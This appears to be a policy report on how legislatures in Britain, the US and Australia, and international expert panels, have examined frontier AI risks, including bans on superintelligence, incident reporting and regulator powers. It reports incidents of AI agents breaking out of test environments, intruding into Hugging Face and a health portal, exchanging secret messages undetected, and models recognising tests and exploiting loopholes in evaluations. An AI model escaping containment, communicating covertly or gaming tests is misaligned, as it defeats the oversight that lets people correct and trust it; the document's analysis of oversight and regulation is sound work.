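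Mollick put his own concern at about five. He was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, but he told the committee that it should still listen to "the 11s". He also gave a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including reassuring ones. In 2022, some of the world's best forecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it that year. Since nobody can foresee most of AI's effects, Mollick wanted a public body that stays close to the frontier and responds quickly as harms appear.

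In a passage quoted by Rijo, the committee recommended banning the development and provision of "very powerful AI systems" that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. It gives superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most tasks) as examples. Most of the report, however, is about harms that people already suffer. Its summary does not mention superintelligence, and the contents list in the version printed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights has no heading for it.

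This ban is broader than what Yampolskiy requested in that it includes AGI as well as superintelligence. If his forecast is right, it could affect commercial products within a few years. It covers only systems that "risk" causing great harm, so someone would have to decide which ones do. A British ban on development would affect Google DeepMind most, because many of its staff are in London. American and Chinese companies could continue development at home, but the ban on provision would stop them from selling the resulting systems in Britain.

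The rest of the committee's proposed AI Bill would work roughly as follows, according to Rijo:

- Parliament would write broad principles into law and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update.
- Low-risk uses such as shopping and planning social events would face light requirements. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
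- Everyone in the supply chain, including the developer, would have a duty to look for and reduce risks, depending on their role.
- Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for.
- A new independent regulator could take a system off the market.
- Besides the most powerful systems, the law would ban subliminal techniques, AI that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the exact list.

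The bill would also put into effect the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Narayan told the committee in February that this would take a great deal of work, but that he saw no significant obstacle to it.

### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The Business Committee started a month after the Joint Committee reported, and with a narrower interest in whether frontier AI is safe. Byrne's committee had invited the four developers in September. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it published some of the questions it might ask:

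- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require testing before release?
- Would they accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model and evidence that human control may be failing?
- What stops competition between companies or countries from driving safety standards down?

The witnesses appeared in a well-chosen order. Former employees of AI companies spoke first, MPs then put their evidence to the developers, and AISI and senior officials came last. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee allotted only about an hour to each panel, according to the witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), which left each of the four developers perhaps 15 minutes. Three of the developers' four representatives held policy jobs, so MPs were mainly questioning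 people who deal with governments rather than the engineers who run the tests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said the industry's risk tolerance was "catastrophically high". *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo felt pressure to soften his public statements while at OpenAI, and that he said the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous.

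These accounts deserve some weight because they are first-hand descriptions of how OpenAI treated its staff, but they are old. Adler left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed. Kokotajlo left earlier that year and had been making similar criticisms in public ever since. Neither could tell MPs much about what OpenAI knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

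Byrne formally launched the inquiry the next day. Commenting on the other two panels in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he said MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" about the rules needed to keep people safe. This is a politician's summary and does not specify which rules each company would accept, but it suggests that the committee did not get a common industry position on the questions it had published.

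The officials' evidence was more revealing because, according to Byrne, they admitted that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. This supported what the journalist Breese (2026) had reported five days earlier in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### *Guardrails for growth* and its ten gaps

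The Business Committee agreed its first report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, though it could also draw on evidence it had taken in April about AI and work. This speed is good evidence against the complaint that inquiries are too slow for AI. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats.

The committee begins by calculating, from OECD estimates of productivity growth, that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output over the next decade. It argues that businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems have damaged that trust. On this view, safety rules would help growth, whereas one of the peers in January had feared they might hold it back. The £38 billion figure is the top of a wide range, and the committee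 does not estimate in its summary how much adoption depends on trust.

The committee then identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each.

1. **Acceptable harm.** Britain has no agreed definition of which harms from frontier AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. The committee wants the government to decide this and answer to Parliament for it. Rough notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are, so any threshold will be partly a political choice.
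2. **Access to models.** AISI depends on developers' consent to examine a model before release, and the committee identifies the missing statutory power as a gap.
3. **Independent verification.** Nobody has to check a developer's claims about safety. If AISI's assessment of a model is worse than the company's own, nothing guarantees that the company will act on it.
4. **Training and internal use.** A model can do damage before release, while the developer is training it or its staff are using it, as the Hugging Face break-in demonstrated. The committee calls for controls at this stage and for containment that someone can enforce.
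5. **Evidence before release.** Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The safety case that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023 is one form such evidence could take.
6. **Incident reporting.** Developers have no general duty to report serious AI incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, will require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but a model that deceived its testers without attacking anyone would probably not count.
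7. **The power to stop.** No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. Narayan's answer to Chakrabarti in February had already pointed to this.
8. **Irreversible release.** Safeguards are too weak for the publication of a model's weights, which is irreversible. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adopt and could spread widely through the British economy.
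9. **Liability and redress.** People whom AI harms may have no adequate way to get compensation or hold anyone responsible. The Joint Committee reached the same conclusion.
10. **Whistleblowers.** Employees who reveal safety problems have too little protection. Kokotajlo's and Adler's evidence shows why this matters, since an outsider could not have described the pressure they felt.

The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator with the power to stop a model needs a rule for when to use that power, and a developer cannot show that a risk is acceptable until someone defines "acceptable". The committee's summary does not rank the gaps, but a government that filled the other nine but not this one would probably have to argue with developers case by case.

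The committee's aims on access are also in some tension. It says that voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible and that Britain must protect it, yet it wants powers that do not depend on cooperation. A company facing a legal demand might share only what the law requires, or release its product later in Britain than elsewhere. Narayan's satisfaction with the voluntary system is reasonable as long as developers keep cooperating, but ministers have not answered the committee's question about what would happen if one of them stopped.

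The committee acknowledges that most developers are outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still make statutory access, evidence before release and incident reporting conditions of selling there. Controls on training and internal use would be much harder to apply to a laboratory in California, and British law could do almost nothing about weights that a Chinese company has already published.

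### The five approaches

The committee thinks that no single kind of law will be enough and that five may be needed together. Targeted rules would deal with known risks. A statutory duty would require developers to prevent harm. A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies. Criminal law would punish those who misuse models to cause harm. Finally, Britain would work with other countries towards a convention on AI safety, on which the committee has issued a call for evidence.

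The committee wants to combine these approaches, which makes sense because each has limits. Targeted rules cover only foreseen harms. A general duty covers more, but developers may not know how to comply with it. Rights and remedies mostly help after the damage is done, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic. Criminal penalties may deter someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but they do little about loss of control, which may happen without anyone committing a crime. A convention could cover foreign developers if their governments join.

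This approach would complicate compliance, since a company might have to satisfy a specific rule, a general duty and a rights framework at once, with more than one body enforcing them. The committee therefore asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
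|---|---|---|
| Inquiry began | July 2025 | October 2026; it remains open |
| Main concern | Discrimination, privacy and redress | Safety and security of frontier AI |
| Main demand | An AI Bill and a new regulator | Action on ten gaps through five kinds of measure |
| Superintelligence | Ban very powerful systems that risk very serious harm | No ban among the five approaches |
| Government response due | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-January 2027 |

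### The government's response so far

The deadline for the government to answer the Joint Committee has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group gave evidence to the inquiry and has since joined other organisations in writing to the Prime Minister to complain. The government still has until January to answer the Business Committee.

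Burnham has meanwhile changed the government's tone. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, and read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It stressed its uncertainty but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

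This was a long way from Narayan's evidence nine months earlier. In February Narayan had welcomed a shift in international discussion from "super long-term risk" to people's everyday experience. Burnham now warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He offered four principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

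- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Byrne told Burnham that these echoed his committee's report, and they clearly overlap with it on incidents and independent checks. But Burnham presented them as a basis for international agreement, and at home he has only asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. His office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and promised to pass the cyber security bill. It also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. The announcement did not include an AI Bill or legal powers for AISI.

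Byrne then asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had, he said, recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company that wants governments to intervene may still object to a particular disclosure.

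### What Parliament found out

The inquiries have revealed more about the government than about the companies. A minister told the Joint Committee that he had seen no overall analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, and officials confirmed that the government had not decided how or when to act. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That figure and AISI's letter helped MPs understand why ministers had become more worried.

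Much of the rest was already public, some of it in the UN Panel's July report. The Business Committee's list of gaps is still useful because it turns a general worry into ten specific points that the government can accept or refuse, and the committee has said it will track the replies.

Neither committee's summary uses a developer's internal records. Parliament therefore still does not know what OpenAI's staff had been told about the risk of an escape before the Hugging Face break-in, or what the four companies' unreleased models can do. The Business Committee could ask for those records as its inquiry continues, but OpenAI and the other American companies could refuse.

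## Inquiries and proposed commissions in other countries

Legislators outside Britain have mostly studied AI through hearings and committees that relied on companies to cooperate. The strongest use of legal powers so far was in October 2026, when an American consumer regulator ordered two frontier developers to produce documents about safety incidents.

### Forums and hearings in the US Congress

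In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine forums on AI for their fellow senators, mostly in private. The title of one mentioned "doomsday scenarios", so loss of control was within scope. Experts and chief executives attended voluntarily. Privacy may have made them more candid, but it also prevented the public from seeing how well their claims stood up to questioning.

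The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024. They wanted the government to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. A forum on doomsday scenarios led mainly to a request that Senate committees study AGI further, by defining the term better and assessing how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be.

In July 2023 a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a public hearing with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, then proposed that an independent body should license developers of advanced models. In September 2024 the subcommittee heard publicly from former OpenAI insiders. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law to regulate frontier models.

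The US Congress also let a bill for a national AI commission expire. Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo had introduced it in the House of Representatives in June 2023. Each party would have chosen half of the 20 members, much as with the 9/11 Commission. The commission would have studied how to regulate AI in general, and loss of control would have been at most one part of its work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

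Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, concluded that the danger was already clear enough to legislate, and announced their bill on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it that day, but his press release called it "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public.

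Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar based their case for banning artificial superintelligence on recent incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if a model became too dangerous, and accused all three of failing to act on them.

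Sanders and Casar summarise their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release, with advice from a board of AI experts. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the authorities dissolve it. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence abroad.

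The summary defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Its definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet this definition, since they outscore specialists on many examinations. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be harder to test for.

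The two documents also differ on models that can resist being shut down. The press release includes them in the ban, whereas in the summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A developer would therefore have to destroy such a model under the press release's version, but only repair it under the summary's.

In March, Sanders had introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would have halted construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to a committee. The September bill is an attempt to write such a law. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a milder alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have the government's standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely. Neither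 the September bill nor the Stop Rogue AI Act had become law by early December.

### The Federal Trade Commission investigation

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively".

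Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Consumer protection law is poorly suited to loss of control. If an unreleased model breaks into another firm's computers, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer or seen its advertising. The request for marketing material suggests that FTC lawyers might still build a case by comparing what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff knew. Records of internal warnings about an agent escaping, which British MPs have not seen, could be relevant. The public may not see them either, since the FTC's standing authority to issue such demands covers "nonpublic investigations", according to *FTC authorizes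 compulsory process for AI-related products and services*, a notice republished by the New Hampshire Banking Department.

The investigation's independence is also open to question. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in early October that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thought the testimony demands appeared to confirm this. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI received a document demand of similar length on the same day. But Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named as a target for testimony, and the FTC did so on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors.

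### Australia's 2024 Senate inquiry

In March 2024, the Australian Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which mainly examined the uptake of AI. The terms of reference in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* list bias, discrimination and error as examples of harm, followed by threats to democracy and the environment. They do not mention loss of control, although a general reference to "risks and harms" left room for the committee to consider it.

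Several of the 245 public submissions tried to use that latitude. *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, by the Australian policy group Good Ancestors, describes the group's request for an AI safety institute that would evaluate advanced systems, promote research on frontier safety and work with similar bodies abroad. The group also wanted import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which would make it harder for someone to build a virus with a model's help.

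In a letter later published as *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, software engineer Hunter Jay told senators that AI could kill everyone on Earth before they campaigned for re-election in 2031. He accepted that existing systems posed no such risk, but worried about a later system that could copy itself and was more capable than people at nearly every task. He also asked for a safety institute that would both test models and develop methods for controlling AI.

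The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* has a separate four-paragraph section on advanced AI risk. The section defines frontier AI, gives evading human control as an example of a dangerous capability, and recounts what Australia agreed to at Bletchley Park. It does not give the committee's own view on how likely a catastrophe is. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, the independent senator went further and recommended that the next budget fund a national AI safety centre.

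The committee also found that companies disclosed little when they were not compelled to answer. It asked Google which of 28 products had supplied user data for training its models, and Google referred it to a privacy policy. Amazon said it did not disclose specific sources of training data. Meta would not say whether it used private messages from WhatsApp. These questions were about privacy, and companies would probably have resisted questions about a dangerous unreleased model more strongly.

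The Australian Government (2026) responded on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the final report. It announced A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models but "not be a regulator". It otherwise relied mainly on existing laws. The submissions had asked for such an institute, though Jay wanted it to have a broader role than the government described.

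Jay complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that ministers had ignored both misuse and loss of control. He is right about loss of control, which the government's response does not discuss. He overstates his case on misuse, because the government's response mentions a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. His comparison with nuclear power is stronger. A government answering a report on nuclear energy would be expected to discuss physical safety, even if the report was mainly about adoption.

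### Australia's new inquiries in 2026

On 20 August 2026 both houses of the Australian Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the opposition had proposed and the government had agreed to. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's proponents, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), referred to "moral, strategic and economic challenges". *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's account by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lists existing law, national security, data sovereignty, productivity and copyright among the committee's subjects, but not loss of control.

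Submissions to the committee closed on 14 September, and its final report was due by 30 November. A petition hosted by GetUp, a campaign group, objected that the two main parties dominated the committee and had probably already decided what it would find. The tight schedule it cites as its reason is weak evidence that the outcome was fixed, but people did have little time to respond, and that complaint is fair.

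In September Australians learned that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a web portal linked to the health system. The incident brought loss of control into the inquiry, whether or not its terms mentioned it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the committee in early October. He repeated the company's apology and described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online without permission. He also supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

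Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, thought the committee had been too easy on Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not sent the committee harder questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Duniam's question was fair, but the committee could also have heard Walsh before Kwon, much as Britain's Business Committee heard the industry's critics first.

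On 12 October the committee sent early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. It recommended that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to them. The access requirement is a sensible use of Australia's leverage, though it would not cover models trained elsewhere.

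Pocock said the prime minister's office had vetted the letter, and the news agency AAP saw a draft on which a senior adviser had made suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Duniam both insisted they were working independently, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The marked-up draft is good evidence that the office saw the letter early, but it does not establish that the adviser changed the committee's mind.

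The government proposed an AI safety regulator on 10 November, before the committee had finished its inquiry. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* connects the proposal with the health portal breach. Seven months earlier, ministers had been content with an institute that could not regulate. The breach probably did more than the inquiry to change their position, but the change began before either. By August the government had promised mandatory AI standards and legislation in early 2027. The government also ordered its own review of the breach by the prime minister's department (PM&C, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*).

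The committee's final report, published in November, contains more than 40 recommendations. It supports the new regulator and calls for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Parliament's audit committee had proposed a similar committee to oversee how the public service handles AI, according to GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use*. A select committee stops work once it has reported, whereas a permanent committee could return to a company that had left questions unanswered.

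South Australia has chosen the most powerful form of inquiry, a royal commission. Its premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced the commission in August, and SBS News' *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* (2026) called it the country's first major inquiry into AI. The chair is Iain Ross, an economist and former Federal Court judge. The other members are Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, and Kate Pounder, a former head of the technology industry's lobby group who has also worked with OpenAI. They should report in mid-2027.

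The commission can summon witnesses under state law, but its task hardly requires it. According to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026), the terms of reference cover productivity, jobs, schools, public trust and the safe use of AI. The commissioners plan to run forums, surveys and industry roundtables. They could treat loss of control as one of the "risks and challenges" in their terms, but they are not obliged to.

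### A meeting at the European Parliament

In February 2026, members of the European Parliament met campaigners and researchers in Brussels to discuss catastrophic risk. Maxime Fournes, head of the campaign group PauseAI, asked them to support pausing the development of superintelligence. He argued that the EU's AI Act was not designed for that risk, and that Europe had leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Russell told them that the world was on a path towards loss of control.

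The only detailed account is the campaign's own, PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. It reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, agreed that loss of control was a real threat, and that Saskia Bricmont said political momentum was building for a moratorium. Neither statement committed the Parliament to anything.

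The meeting was not an inquiry. It had no terms of reference or legal powers, and nobody was responsible for checking what the speakers said. Benifei, for example, cited the International Monetary Fund as predicting that AI would replace 60% of jobs in advanced economies. The Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of those jobs, and that roughly half of the affected jobs might benefit. A committee's staff would normally have caught the difference before publishing a report.

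### Why catastrophic risk gets little room

An inquiry's terms of reference often settle its subject before anyone gives evidence. The terms of the Australian Senate's May 2026 inquiry, *Artificial intelligence and data centres*, cover water, energy and local communities, so a witness who wanted to discuss loss of control of AI would have to rely on the final line about "related matters". Regulators face a similar limit. In a 2025 study of existing products, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots.

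Many legislators also see AI mainly as an economic opportunity that a cautious country could miss. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, the opposition members of the 2024 Senate committee, called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges. Their *Dissenting report* nevertheless argued that safeguards should not get in the way of AI's potential benefits. Malinauskas said he wanted to put people's interests first and make his state a leader in AI policy. The federal government's April response compared AI to electricity and the internet. If that comparison is right, the main task is to spread the benefits and manage familiar harms.

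Jurisdiction probably matters too. A government in Adelaide or Canberra can retrain workers, change what schools do and rewrite privacy law, but it has far less influence over how a company in California trains its next model. An inquiry into jobs is therefore more likely to produce recommendations that ministers can carry out.

A worker rejected by a faulty hiring system can tell a committee what happened, but until 2026, witnesses on loss of control could offer mostly forecasts and laboratory experiments. Jay thought some people also played down the risk because it sounded fantastical and they did not want to seem weird. The break-ins of 2026 weakened both obstacles by giving legislators real events to ask about.

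Organisations that promote AI may also be poorly placed to warn about it. Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, told the 2024 committee that Australia's National AI Centre had a "competing requirement with safety" because its job was to encourage adoption. A committee on "adopting" AI has a milder version of the same problem. However, adoption and safety do not always conflict. The 2024 committee cited a government paper that attributed Australia's low use of AI partly to a lack of public trust, and Britain's Business Committee later made a similar argument.

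| Inquiry or proposal | Who asked for it | Was loss of control in scope? | Did it use compulsory powers? | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate forums, 2023 | Schumer and three other senators | Yes, in one forum | No | No frontier AI law by January 2025 |
| US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings, 2023–24 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Yes | No; witnesses came voluntarily | Congress did not adopt their licensing plan |
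| US national AI commission bill, 2023 | Lieu, Buck and Eshoo | Not specifically | Never set up | The bill expired |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Yes; it is the bill's main concern | Not law | No vote by early December 2026 |
| FTC investigation, 2026 | The FTC | Only through consumer harm | Yes, for documents and testimony | Investigation continues |
| Australian Senate committee, 2024 | The Senate | Marginally | No known use; companies left questions unanswered | Funded a safety institute and relied on existing law |
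| Australian joint committee, 2026 | The opposition, with government support | Not a listed theme, but the OpenAI breach raised it | No known use | Proposed a safety regulator before the final report |
| South Australian royal commission, 2026 | The state government | Not specifically | Available, but it plans mainly to consult | Report due in mid-2027 |
| European Parliament meeting, 2026 | Campaigners and some MEPs | Yes | It had none | No formal action followed from the meeting |

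## The two international scientific assessments of AI

Legislators assessing the dangers of frontier AI can also consult two reviews of the research, which international groups of experts write for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and is in its second edition. The UN Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Both cover loss of control, which many of the parliamentary inquiries barely discussed. However, neither group runs experiments or can make companies hand over documents, so both depend on what scientists and developers have published.

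| Step | International AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN Panel (preliminary report, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Governments at the Bletchley summit, with Britain in charge | The UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the authors | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers; other governments nominate advisers only | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them |
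| What they may review | Existing research on general-purpose AI, mainly risks at the frontier | Existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| How they record disagreement | They describe the range of expert opinion | They publish a "broad consensus" |
| Who can change the text | The writers, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members |
| Who pays | Mainly Britain | The UN's existing budget, three governments and a private fund |

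### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of what scientists knew about advanced AI, and Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim edition by 75 experts came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February, in time for the summit in New Delhi.

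The writing team had over 30 members. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the writers then sent a consolidated draft for review to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The published list includes China, India, the EU and the UN but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

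None of these reviewers could require a change. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text. This limit matters most for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all reviewed a report on the risks of their own products. Their staff can correct mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they also have an interest in milder wording. Their influence would be easier to judge if the comments and the writers' replies were public.

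The contributors hold different views on AI. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. They also include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Sayash Kapoor, who developed that argument with Narayanan, was one of the writers.

Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted governments to pay attention because the harm could be so severe. Contributors do not have to agree with the whole text, and a disclaimer in the 2026 edition says the report does not necessarily represent even the chair's views.

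The British government owns the copyright, and AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026).

The report does not recommend policies. It assesses how well safeguards work, including for models with published weights, but leaves governments to decide whether to require them. This probably helps keep countries with very different policies involved, and it means that both ministers who oppose regulation and campaigners who want a ban can quote the report accurately.

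### What the second edition found

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but kept sections on jobs and human autonomy.

The report found that criminals were using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Individual cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common such misuse is. Security analyses by AI companies showed that criminals and government-linked groups were also using AI in cyberattacks.

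The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice could succeed.

The International AI Safety Report divides malfunctions into unreliability and loss of control. AI systems still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Agents make these failures more dangerous because they can act before anyone notices the mistake. Existing techniques reduce the failure rate, but not by enough for many high-stakes uses.

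The February edition judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. This sounds more reassuring than the UN Panel's later warnings, partly because the two groups define the term differently. The Safety Report counts a case as loss of control only if an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would not meet that definition, because people stopped them. The Panel asks only whether humans can *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system, and the break-in is much stronger evidence on that question.

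Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This may be the finding with the most serious consequences for governments, because a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these mostly remained voluntary, and unreliable tests would weaken any framework that depends on their results.

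### Resolution 79/325

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets these rules:

- **Members.** Forty people serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
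- **Selection.** The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them.
- **Leadership.** Members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They can also elect as many as three vice-chairs.
- **Output.** The Panel produces one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report a year, and thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.
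- **Material.** It synthesises and analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Members must keep doing so after appointment.
- **Money.** The UN provides staff support from existing resources. Governments, companies, foundations and others may make voluntary contributions, which must be public.
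- **Continuation.** The Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology.

The resolution also excludes AI for military purposes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has interpreted this as excluding chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. It can therefore assess whether a model would help an amateur make a virus, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme. Cyberattacks are harder to divide into military and non-military. The Panel's July report describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals, armies and OpenBSD's maintainers could all use the same ability.

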